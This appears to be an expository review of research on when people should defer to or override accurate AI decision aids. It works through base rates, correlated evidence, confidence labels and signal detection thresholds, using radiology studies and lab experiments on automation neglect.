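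The researchers interpret the drift toward dengue as the AI's bias amplifying the participants' neglect of base rates. But in the balanced condition they had spread the diseases evenly across the patients, even though their instructions gave dengue a low base rate. Anyone who relied on that base rate would have misdiagnosed many of these patients.

### How often the AI is right

Defenders of deference can also appeal to a base rate. When the radiologist and the AI disagreed in the earlier example, the AI was right 73% of the time. If she overrides it because a scan looks clear to her, she neglects that base rate, like Kahneman's recruiter, who was so impressed by one CV that he forgot to ask how such cases usually turn out.

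This is a fair reply, but the base rate of a tumour differs from the base rate of the AI being right, and a defender has to choose the right track record. The screening AI is right about 90% of all patients, 99.9% of those it clears and 8.3% of those it flags. Anyone who cites the 90% as a reason to believe a flag makes the mistake that Mikhaylova and colleagues describe. The record for flags alone gives 8.3%, the same as Bayes' rule, because it already reflects how rare tumours are, so someone who has this record can use it without applying the 1% base rate again.

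She can often do better by narrowing the record further. On the blurred scans, for example, the AI was right in only 40% of disagreements, and that rate is more relevant than the overall 73% in deciding whether to defer on one. But narrower groups contain fewer cases. If the AI and the radiologist have disagreed about only three children with a particular rare tumour, those results are a poor guide to the fourth, and she may have to rely on the record for a wider group or on other evidence.

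### When both read the same image

When a radiologist reads a scan herself and agrees with the AI, her agreement can be strong evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them puts the chance of disease at 6.5%, and flags from both put it at 83.1%.

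The second figure is correct only if the doctor's and the AI's judgements are independent once we know whether the patient is sick. Among healthy people, the doctor must be no more likely to raise a false alarm when the AI has raised one. This is doubtful if both are looking at the same image, since a harmless scar that resembles a tumour could fool them both. Suppose the doctor also flags half of the healthy patients whom the AI wrongly flags, and 85% of the sick patients whom it rightly flags. Her agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.7 (0.85 ÷ 0.5), compared with 70 for an independent flag. The chance of disease when both flag a patient is about 11%, and if she believes it is 83%, she has counted the same evidence twice.

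Double counting can make a person's estimate less accurate than it would have been without the AI. Suppose a doctor has ten independent measurements of some quantity, each with an error variance of 1, and the AI reports the average of five of them. The report gives her no new information. If she treats it as the average of five additional measurements, she counts those five twice, and the mean squared error of her estimate rises from 0.100 to 0.111.

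Amin and colleagues build a general model of this error, which they call correlation neglect. Their results depend on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If the overlap is small, she benefits from the AI even though she misjudges how much of its information is new. If it is moderate, a weak AI harms her decisions, but a strong enough one improves them. If it is large, the decision is best left to whichever of the two performs better alone. These results assume that she never learns to allow for the overlap. The extra information could not harm someone who allowed for it perfectly.

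Nalisnick and colleagues tested a related prediction with a formula that combines an AI's probabilities with a human's answer and assumes that the two are independent in this way. They applied it to photographs that 145 people had classified, and varied how well calibrated the AI was. The best-calibrated AI never produced the best combined predictions. In a second test, with pictures of skin lesions and simulated humans, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated AI when the simulated human saw the same picture as the AI, and with the best-calibrated AI when the simulated human had only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion. This fits the double-counting explanation, because the better an AI's probability reflects what is in the picture, the less anyone can add by looking at it again. A radiologist who has talked to the patient may have more to add than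 one who has only read the scan.

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface to remedy base-rate neglect, but it has the same difficulty. The user sees the case, including the image or data that the AI will use, and gives her own answer with a probability. She then sees the AI's answer and error rates, and the system combines her probability with the AI's answer by Bayes' rule. The calculation works if her probability reflects only the base rate or other evidence independent of the AI's. If she reached it by studying the image, the system will count the image twice. The interface is still a prototype, and a trial would need to check for this double counting.

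### Stated confidence

An AI can also label each answer with a confidence level. These labels are useful evidence if high-confidence answers are right more often than low-confidence ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied how such labels affect people who have not been told whether the labels are reliable. Their 184 participants tried 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering alone, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer.

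The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten of the 20 puzzles. Its confidence label matched the result on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. The label was misleading on seven and "medium" on the other five. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones.

People followed confident advice more readily whether or not it was right. For wrong advice, Fregosi and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of giving up a right answer to keeping it, which was 0.46 when the AI expressed high confidence and 0.14 when it expressed low confidence. For right advice, the odds ratio of keeping a wrong answer to correcting it was 0.53 with high confidence and 5.96 with low confidence. When the AI expressed low confidence, participants therefore resisted more bad advice but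 also rejected a great deal of good advice.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were misleading. A simpler explanation is that they believed the labels throughout. Anyone who accepted confident answers and rejected hesitant ones would do well on the eight puzzles with reliable labels and badly on the seven with misleading ones, without noticing any difference between the two sets. Participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves, as the researchers acknowledge.

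The experiment also applies "miscalibrated" to individual answers, which is unusual. A calibrated AI will be wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and a person who believes one of those wrong answers has not misread the evidence. But the labels in this experiment were poor evidence because, excluding the "medium" ones, only 8 of 15 matched whether the answer was correct. Participants would have done well to ignore the labels and consider the AI's overall record, had they known it. They would have solved half of the puzzles by accepting every answer, compared with the 26% that people solved alone in a pilot study.

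## When a user should override an accurate AI

People who can solve only a quarter of a set of logic puzzles on their own have little evidence to weigh against an AI's advice. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time has much more, and on some scans her evidence should outweigh the answer of an AI that is right 90% of the time. Signal detection theory, which describes how people sort uncertain cases into two kinds, such as scans with and without a tumour, can be used to calculate how strong her evidence has to be.

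### Evidence and thresholds

Each scan leaves the radiologist with an impression of how much it looks like cancer, which the theory represents as a number. Scans with a tumour tend to produce higher numbers than healthy scans, but the two ranges overlap, because some tumours are faint and some harmless scars look alarming. In the simplest version, the numbers for the two kinds of scan follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is her discriminability, or d′ ("d prime"). With a d′ of 0 she is guessing, and with a d′ of 5 she is almost never wrong.

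She also needs a decision threshold, the point on the scale above which she reports a tumour. If she lowers it, she will catch more tumours and raise more false alarms, but her d′ will stay the same. Researchers can work out d′ from her answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate and false-alarm rate are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If she is right about 80% of each kind of scan, her d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68.

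Two people can be equally accurate but require different amounts of evidence before deciding. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that designs built around an AI's recommendation led users to require less evidence than they did with other designs, though overall accuracy was similar. The paper treats this as a hidden bias because requiring less evidence can mean more false accusations. But people should require less evidence when a miss is worse than a false alarm, so the shift alone doesn't show that anyone decided badly.

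### The rule for overriding

Assume for now that half of the scans contain a tumour, that both kinds of error are equally bad, and that the AI is right about 90% of scans with a tumour and 90% of scans without one. Assume also that, within each of these groups, its errors are independent of the radiologist's. Suppose the AI marks a scan as clear. It is nine times as likely to do this for a scan without a tumour as for one with a tumour, so before the radiologist looks, the odds are 9 to 1 that the scan is clear. If she then sees something suspicious that is four times as probable with a tumour as without one, the odds are still 9 to 4 that the scan is clear, and she should accept the AI's answer even though she would have reported a tumour on her own. She should override it only if her evidence is more than nine times as probable with a tumour as without one.

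The general rule is:

override when the likelihood ratio of her evidence against the AI's answer > the likelihood ratio of the AI's output in favour of it

With equal base rates, this means she should override a 90% accurate AI only if the image alone would make her more than 90% sure of the opposite answer. If she is less sure than that, she should accept the AI's answer, even if she would have chosen the opposite answer on her own.

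The bell curves show how often her evidence will be that strong. When they have the same width, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio equals d′ times the distance from the midpoint between the peaks. A ratio of 9 therefore lies 1.31 standard deviations from the midpoint. Out of 1,000 scans, she will be more than 90% sure of her own answer on 337, and the AI will agree with her on 291 of those. She will override it on the other 46, correctly on 32 and wrongly on 14. She will therefore get 918 scans right, compared with 900 for the AI alone.

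Her own answer would have differed from the AI's on 260 scans, of which only the AI is right on 180 and only she is right on 80. Her best policy is to defer to the AI on 214 of the 260, although she will then accept some wrong answers that she would have got right alone.

With a 99% accurate AI, the required likelihood ratio is 99, and she should override on about 1 scan in 2,100. If she reads 50 scans each working day, that is about once every two months. These overrides would give her about 12 more right answers in 100,000 scans.

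She does better if the AI reports how strong its evidence is instead of only "tumour" or "clear", because she can give way when it is sure and rely more on herself when it is nearly undecided. If both parties' evidence follows bell curves and their errors are independent, the best possible combination has

combined d′ = √(human d′² + AI d′²)

The 90% accurate AI has a d′ of 2.56, so the combined d′ is 3.07, or 93.7% accuracy. With the 99% accurate AI, the best combination reaches 99.3%. That would remove a third of the AI's errors, compared with about one in a hundred when she sees only its yes-or-no answers.

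All of these figures assume independent errors, so they are too favourable to a radiologist who reads the same image as the AI. They also depend on how accurate the AI is on the kind of scan in front of her. If it is right only 60% of the time on such scans, she needs to be just over 60% sure to override it. Knowing that the AI is less accurate on these scans can therefore give her good reason to override it even when the image is not especially clear.

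### When one error is worse than the other

Meyer and Kuchar (2021), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give a rule that also covers unequal base rates and costs. In the radiologist's case, she should report a tumour when

likelihood ratio of her evidence for a tumour > odds against a tumour after the AI's output × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed tumour)

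The cost of each error is how much worse it is than the right answer. If a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and half of the scans contain a tumour, she should override a "no tumour" result whenever her likelihood ratio exceeds 0.9 (9 ÷ 10). She should therefore report a tumour even if her own reading of the image favours neither answer, which is a ratio of 1. To override a tumour result, she would need evidence more than 90 times as probable on a healthy scan as on one with a tumour.

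Under this policy she overrides 28% of the clear results and almost none of the tumour results. She makes 156 errors in 1,000 scans, compared with the AI's 100, but misses only 9 tumours instead of 50. If a false alarm has a harm score of 1 and a missed tumour has a score of 10, the total harm falls from 550 to 239. An experimenter who counted right answers would conclude that she relied too little on the AI.

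This calculation assumes that the AI's developers treated both errors as equally bad. If they had set it to flag anything doubtful, a clear result would be much stronger evidence, and she would have less reason to override it. A low base rate also gives her less reason to override. In the screening programme where 1% of patients have a tumour, a clear result leaves odds of 891 to 1 against a tumour. Even if a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, her own evidence would need a likelihood ratio above 89 to justify an override.

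A user may also have reason to override an accurate AI if relying on it would hurt her evaluation. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who switches to the AI's recommendation when her confidence in her own choice falls below a cutoff. If an evaluator can see that she relied on the AI and lowers her rating for it, her best cutoff falls, so she keeps some answers that she knows the AI would probably have improved. She relies on the AI too little to maximize accuracy, but she is acting rationally given how the evaluator scores her.

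### What happens when the threshold is wrong

To follow the rule, the radiologist has to know how strong her evidence is. If she is overconfident, she will override too often. For example, if she treats a likelihood ratio of 3 as though it were 9, she has moved her threshold only half as far toward the AI's answer as she should have, on a logarithmic scale. Someone who judges the image correctly but underestimates the AI will make the same overrides, so we can't tell from a radiologist's decisions alone which mistake she is making.

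| When she overrides | 90% AI: overrides | 90% AI: right answers | 99% AI: overrides | 99% AI: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 90.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| At the best threshold (ratio of 9 or 99) | 4.6% | 91.8% | 0.05% | 99.0% |
| After half the right shift (ratio of 3 or about 10) | 11.8% | 89.7% | 1.7% | 97.9% |
| Whenever her own answer differs | 26.0% | 80.0% | 20.6% | 80.0% |

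With the 90% AI, a radiologist who makes half the right shift does slightly worse than if she had never overridden it. With the 99% AI, she makes twice as many errors as if she had never overridden it. Making twice the right shift does less harm, because excessive trust can at worst reduce her to the AI's own accuracy. With the 90% AI, she would then override only when her likelihood ratio exceeds 81, and she would still get 90.4% right.

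Meyer and Kuchar find the same asymmetry across a range of abilities. They also show that a person and a yes-or-no aid gain little from each other unless they are about equally good. When both have a d′ of 1, which is 69% accuracy, the best combination has a d′ of about 1.3, or 74%. When the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person has a d′ of 1, the best combination reaches only 2.06, which raises accuracy from the aid's 84.1% to 84.8%. A fairly small error in how much the person trusts the aid can eliminate that gain.

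### Models of how people use an aid

In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model ("criterion" means threshold). In this model, the aid answers first. If it reports a signal, such as a tumour, the person lowers her threshold for reporting one, and if it reports none, she raises it. The radiologist who follows the override rule uses the best version of this strategy. Studies before 2017 found that people move their thresholds in the right direction, but not far enough. Many researchers took this as evidence that people follow the model with badly chosen thresholds.

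Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, point out that any strategy that leads a person to agree with the aid more often than not will produce the same pattern. They therefore compared people's results with the predictions of seven models, including the best version of Robinson and Sorkin's. Another of the models, "best decides", is plain deference to the better party. It assumes that the person knows whether she or the aid has the higher d′, and that the one with the higher d′ makes every decision.

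The participants, recruited at Flinders University in Australia, played geologists sorting samples of a mineral. Each sample was an image of blue and orange dots, in which each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. On the aided trials, participants first saw the verdict of an aid that they had learned was right 93% of the time (a d′ of 3). The image then appeared and stayed on the screen until they answered, and they were immediately told whether they were right. After practice, each person judged 100 images with the aid and 100 without it.

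In the first experiment, 40 participants saw the aid's verdict and a number for the strength of its evidence. In the second, 37 participants saw only the verdict. In the third, 36 participants saw both, and they gained five points for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one. The table shows how far each model's predicted d′ was from the observed d′ in the pooled data.

| Model | How the person combines the two judgements | Predicted minus observed d′ |
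|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Weights each party's graded evidence by its d′ | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Gives equal weight to both parties' graded evidence | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Shifts her threshold by the right amount after each verdict | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "no" only if she and the aid both reach "no" | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to the party with the higher d′ | +0.29 |
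| Probability matching | Defers to the aid at random, 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement at random | −0.27 |

With the aid, accuracy averaged over the two colours rose from about 84% to about 90% in all three experiments. But participants would have reached 93% by copying the aid's verdict without looking at the image. Only the coin-flip model clearly underestimated their performance, and the probability-matching model came closest to it.

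Participants also gained nothing from the numbers that came with the aid's verdicts, even though these made the two most efficient strategies possible. Simply deferring when the number was high and overriding when it was low would have helped. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people ignored the numbers to save effort. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) describes three further experiments that presented the aid's evidence as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or verbal descriptions. Performance remained highly inefficient in every format.

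### Shifting the threshold too little

Although probability matching predicted the overall results well, people don't seem to have been using it. After each kind of verdict, their thresholds were much less extreme than random deference at 93% would produce. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent criterion model with the thresholds left free, the average threshold was 0.54 standard deviations below neutral after one verdict and 0.60 above it after the other. These shifts were about half the size of the best ones, which were 1.19 in each direction.

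A rival model, which fitted almost equally well, assumes that each person has a fixed probability of deferring to the aid when they disagree with it, however clear the image looks. To fit the data, these probabilities had to be spread evenly from 0 to 1, meaning participants had no common tendency to rely on the aid or resist it. Bartlett and McCarley thought this unlikely and tentatively preferred the insufficient-shift model. *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) later tested both models with numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The best-fitting model combined the two, with people choosing at random on each trial whether to shift their threshold or defer outright.

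People may shift their thresholds too little for reasons that have little to do with machines. Meyer and Kuchar review a large body of research in which people also adjust too little when signals become rarer or the payoffs change, a pattern called "sluggish beta" after the symbol for the threshold's likelihood ratio. Quality inspectors and people reading dental X-rays show it even without an aid. Some evidence suggests that machines make the problem worse, since McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that teams of a person and an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people. Sluggishness leads people to give a useless aid too much weight, as well as a good aid too little. In experiments where an aid's warnings were unrelated to the truth, participants still responded to them.

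### Better aids and harder tasks

If people respond to every aid in a similar, moderate way, they should come closest to the ideal with a poor aid. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's discrimination and the 60% aid did not, but people came close to the best possible result only with the 60% aid. That result is not evidence of skill, because people lose almost nothing by ignoring a poor aid. For example, a radiologist who is right 80% of the time can gain at most 0.7 of a percentage point from an AI that is right 60% of the time.

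The same thing happens with more realistic tasks. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched coloured X-ray images of luggage for a knife, helped by a 93% reliable aid. Three experiments varied when the aid gave its verdict, how often a knife was present and how sure participants could be about the target. Performance was similar in all three, closest to the coin-flip model and worse than with the coloured dots. If the radiologist settled her disagreements with the 90% accurate AI by coin flip, she would be right only 85% of the time.

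People should defer more on harder tasks, because their own evidence is weaker. Someone who is right only 60% of the time should almost never override an AI that is 90% accurate. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) gave 127 participants tasks of varying difficulty and aids of varying reliability. Participants' performance with the aid fell furthest below the best possible level when the task was hardest and when the aid was most reliable. They had not increased their reliance enough in either case.

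Other results on difficulty are mixed. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants complied less with an aid's advice on harder collision problems, but the aid was also less reliable on those problems, so some of the drop may have been sensible. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had 36 students sort shapes with an 82% accurate aid, a 50% accurate aid or none, and found that the aids helped in the difficult task. Before analysing the results, they excluded four students who were wrong on more than half of the difficult shapes that the better aid got wrong, reasoning that these students were not engaging with the task. That may be true, but a student who had decided to defer to the aid whenever a shape was hard to judge would perform the same way, and excluding such students makes a sample look less deferential than it was.

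### What the shortfall implies about deference

A person's accuracy with an AI differs from the AI's own accuracy only because of her overrides. Each right override adds a right answer and each wrong one removes one:

accuracy with the AI = accuracy of the AI + rate of right overrides − rate of wrong overrides

When participants with a 93% reliable aid score about 90%, their wrong overrides must outnumber their right ones by about three in every hundred cases. Deferring too much can't explain this, because a person who always deferred would have scored 93%, and any participants who did so raised the average. By the payoff standard, if all errors are equally bad, these participants relied on the aid too little. This is automation neglect, the opposite of the over-reliance that users are usually accused of.

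They surely also accepted some wrong verdicts on images they would have judged correctly alone, which the correctness standard counts as over-reliance. Some of them may also have stopped looking carefully at the images. But because they chose their overrides so poorly, trusting the aid less would have lowered their scores further.

In a 1999 study by Moes and others, which Dzindolet and colleagues describe, college students learned that an aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials, yet 67% chose to ignore its decisions. When Dzindolet's team asked participants in one of its own experiments to justify choosing themselves over the aid, 23% wrote that they trusted it less than themselves. These participants had to pick either themselves or the aid for all of the paid trials, so they couldn't have been hoping to follow the aid on some cases and correct it on others.

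Dzindolet's team thought people would neglect an aid if they had already committed to an answer, and misuse it if they saw its answer first. The later experiments count against this explanation. Bartlett and McCarley always showed the aid's answer first, and people still gave it too little weight.

### How far the finding reaches

Most of these participants were students or other young adults sorting simple images, with no other task and nothing serious at stake. They could see the raw evidence on every trial without extra effort, whereas the pilots and radiologists accused of automation bias may never look at it. The experimenters also told participants how accurate the aid was, and feedback after every trial showed them its mistakes. A 93% reliable aid makes about seven mistakes in a hundred trials. A user might never see a mistake from an AI that errs once in 2,000 cases, and could then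 lose whatever suspicion keeps people overriding the 93% aid.

One exception among the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review is a 1974 study in which participants listened for a faint sound with help from a visual cue. When the cue was highly valid, they seem to have over-relied on it by the payoff standard, paying less attention to the sound even though the sound was still the better evidence.

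The finding extends beyond students and coloured dots. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from detecting deepfakes to diagnosing skin cancer, and some of the participants were medical specialists. In 21% of all cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right, but people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In another 13%, the AI disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own right answer 80% of the time. On these pooled figures, disagreements produced about 17.5 right answers per hundred cases, compared with 21 if people had always deferred to the AI and 13 if they had always ignored it.

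Using a signal detection model, Berger and colleagues attribute the shortfall to both poor discrimination between right and wrong advice and too little reliance overall. The averages cover a mix of tasks, and in some of them people with advice did better than the AI alone, so always deferring would not have been best for every task. They propose asking a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, to settle each disagreement. This beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. By the same arithmetic, this also comes to about 21 right answers per hundred cases, no better than accepting the AI's answer every time.

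## Experts who give accurate AI too little weight

Professionals might use an accurate AI better than the amateurs who took part in most of those experiments, because they know the task and can judge how strong their own evidence is. They may also know things the AI doesn't, such as what a patient told the referring doctor, which could give them good reason to override it.

### A trial with 227 radiologists

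Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well professional radiologists use an accurate AI. The 227 participants read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. They always saw the image, and the researchers separately varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and estimated the probability of each possible finding from the image alone. The radiologists reported their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

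Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so the researchers compared each one's readings under different conditions. In one version of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of the four conditions. In another, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 cases four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In a third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

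Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so this trial measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai hospital. The panel read every case with its clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they assigned it was above 50%. The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

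By this measure the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. If you picked one patient with a finding and one without, the AI would give the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. A formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's in the best way would do so 88% of the time, so the radiologists' probabilities added useful information to the AI's.

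Seeing the AI's predictions shrank the average gap between the experts' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but it brought the experts no closer to the panel's verdicts on average. It also made them about 4% slower. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's verdicts by 4%.

The average effect of the AI was near zero because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. A radiologist who used the AI's output correctly would not expect to do worse in any of these groups, because she could always ignore it.

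### Two errors that make each other worse

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues use a model of belief updating that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

log odds after seeing the AI = d × log odds from her own reading + b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's output

Here b is the weight she gives to the AI, and d is the weight she gives to her own reading. Both equal 1 if she combines the evidence correctly and the likelihood ratio measures only what the AI adds to her reading. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as b greater than d, and automation neglect as b less than d. Unlike Mosier and Skitka's definition, this one does not depend on vigilance.

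In the version of the model that fits the data best, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88. Suppose the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 9. If that output were independent of the radiologist's own reading, it should multiply her odds by 9 and raise her probability estimate from 50% to 90%. With a weight of 0.26, it multiplies her odds by only 1.8 and raises her estimate to 64%.

The best-fitting version also assumes that radiologists treat the AI's output as independent of their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect. It is a general form of the double counting that can occur when a doctor and an AI both flag the same image. It can exaggerate the evidence or, worse, make a radiologist change her mind in the wrong direction.

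In the earlier bell-curve example, a radiologist is right about 80% of scans, an AI is right about 90%, and half of the scans contain tumours. This time, their evidence overlaps, with a correlation of 0.5 both among patients with tumours and among patients without. She looks at a scan and is 95% sure that it shows a tumour, while the AI gives 60%. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence for a tumour, she will go up to 97%. But when a tumour is present and the scan looks that alarming to her, the AI usually gives a probability much higher than 60%, so she should lower her estimate to about 79%.

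Radiologists in the trial seem to have made this mistake. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, although the best use of the AI's output would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how treating the AI as independent would change the radiologist's probability. In 22.5% of readings, doing so would move it in the wrong direction, and the AI increased its average distance from the panel by 0.042 (the overall average distance was 0.22). In 25.1%, it would move it in the right direction without going too far, and the AI reduced the distance by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, it might move it too far, and the distance grew by 0.032. Weighted by how common they are, these three effects almost cancel.

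Giving the AI too little weight would not have done this damage by itself. A radiologist who judged correctly what information the AI added, but adjusted her assessment only a quarter as far as she should, would still adjust it in the right direction, so any resulting change in her decision would be for the better.

Perhaps the low weight is a rough way of allowing for the overlap. If two people have read the same image, it makes sense to discount what they say. But the discount should fall more heavily on the less accurate of the two. In the bell-curve model, if ρ is the correlation and r is the radiologist's d′ divided by the AI's, the best weights are

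weight on the AI = (1 − ρr) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

weight on her own reading = (1 − ρ/r) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

For the radiologist in the example, the best weights are 0.90 for the AI and 0.32 for herself, close to the reverse of the weights in the trial. Most radiologists in the trial were closer to the AI in accuracy than she is, so their best weights would differ less. But in this model, anyone less accurate than the AI should give it the larger weight, and most of them gave it much less weight than they gave themselves.

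### Why an assisted radiologist is rarely the best choice

Given how radiologists actually behave, Agarwal and colleagues then work out whether each case should be decided by the AI alone, a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's output, or a radiologist who does. They assume that the AI costs nothing to run and that a radiologist costs $10 per patient. From the radiologists' recommendations, they estimate that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

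When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its output makes the radiologist more accurate, but she is still less accurate than the AI alone. When the AI is unsure, the radiologist is more accurate than the AI, and she does best without seeing its output. She also takes about as long with the AI as without it, so an assisted radiologist is rarely the best choice in either situation.

For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. The most accurate division of work would reduce the harm from errors and save $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with having unaided radiologists read every case.

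The conclusion depends on the errors radiologists make when combining the evidence. If they combined it perfectly and a miss cost $10,000, they should decide 79% of cases with the AI's help. The AI could safely decide the other 21% alone, because the radiologists would reach the same decision. Results also vary between radiologists, and 48% improved on average with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work on these data that found neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who will benefit, though radiologists who judge their own accuracy well tend to gain more.

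### Too little weight compared with what?

An experiment with ordinary people shows how much a finding of neglect can depend on the standard used to judge their responses. For *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) recruited 377 people in the United States and showed each 160 photographs of faces. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here how the AI arrives at its advice.) Participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, read an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

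Participants were right 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it, counting an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 50%. They would have been right 76% of the time if they had always adopted the AI's verdict. In 79% of cases they didn't change their estimate.

People changed their estimates most when the advice contradicted an extreme belief. Those who had put the chance that a person was over 21 at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 32% after reading that the person was more likely over 21. People whose estimates were just across the 50% line from the advice moved by about 8 percentage points. When the advice agreed with an estimate of 90% or more, the average change was less than one point.

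Kovach and colleagues fitted a version of Grether's model to these data and found a weight of 0.51 on the AI's advice and 0.78 on the participant's own estimate. This is automation neglect by Agarwal and colleagues' definition, but the same people also seem to have overreacted. The AI said "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. If this advice were independent evidence, it should have raised an average estimate of 2.5% to no more than 7%, but people raised it to 32%. It should have raised an estimate of 45% to 69%, but people raised it by only a third as much. A single pair of weights hides both patterns, and Grether's model captured only 42% of the predictable variation in people's revisions. Models in which people move part of the way toward a belief that fits the advice captured over 90%.

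Even the figures of 7% and 69% rest on an assumption. Kovach and colleagues point out that when people don't know how advice is produced, there is no unique Bayesian benchmark for how they should respond to it. Suppose a participant sees a young face with a thick beard and estimates a 45% chance that the person is over 21. To use the AI's verdict correctly, she needs to know how often it classifies bearded people as over 21 when they are, and how often it does so when they aren't. If it classifies every bearded face as over 21, she learns nothing from that verdict and is right to stay at 45%. If it is unusually accurate on bearded faces, she should change her estimate a lot.

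The researchers told half of the participants how accurate the AI was overall and how often it was right about people over and under 21. These participants revised their estimates in much the same way as the others. They may have had good reason, because the averages didn't tell them how the AI performed on faces like the one in front of them. Kovach and colleagues note that if nothing is known about the AI's accuracy on such faces, Bayes' rule can justify almost any revision, except to estimates of exactly 0% or 100%, which no evidence should change. Some participants moved away from these extreme estimates, but they may not have meant that they were certain.

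Saying that experts neglect AI advice, like saying that they are biased toward it, therefore requires a norm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from their data how likely a finding was for each combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's output. Their norm, as in the payoff standard, is what an ideal decision maker would conclude from those estimates. The radiologists fell short of it, but they had never seen the data. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs about the AI. Under the strategy standard, which is based on what people could reasonably have expected, radiologists who reasoned well from mistaken beliefs would be blameless unless they should have known better.

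### Agreement with an AI in a working hospital

The radiologists' decisions in the trial did not affect any patient's treatment. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, instead studied real diagnoses of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. An American hospital system introduced an AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The AI moved scans with a suspected clot to the top of the radiologists' queue and marked them with an orange alert. The data cover 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists, some from before the AI was introduced and some from after.

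Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. This could be entirely reasonable, because radiologists diagnosed clots in only about 10% of scans. At that rate, an AI that caught 90% of clots and wrongly flagged 2% of other scans would flag 10.8% of all scans, close to the 10.7% that this one flagged. About 83% of its flags and 99% of its negative results would be right, so radiologists who could always tell whether it was right would show about the same gap in agreement as those in the hospital.

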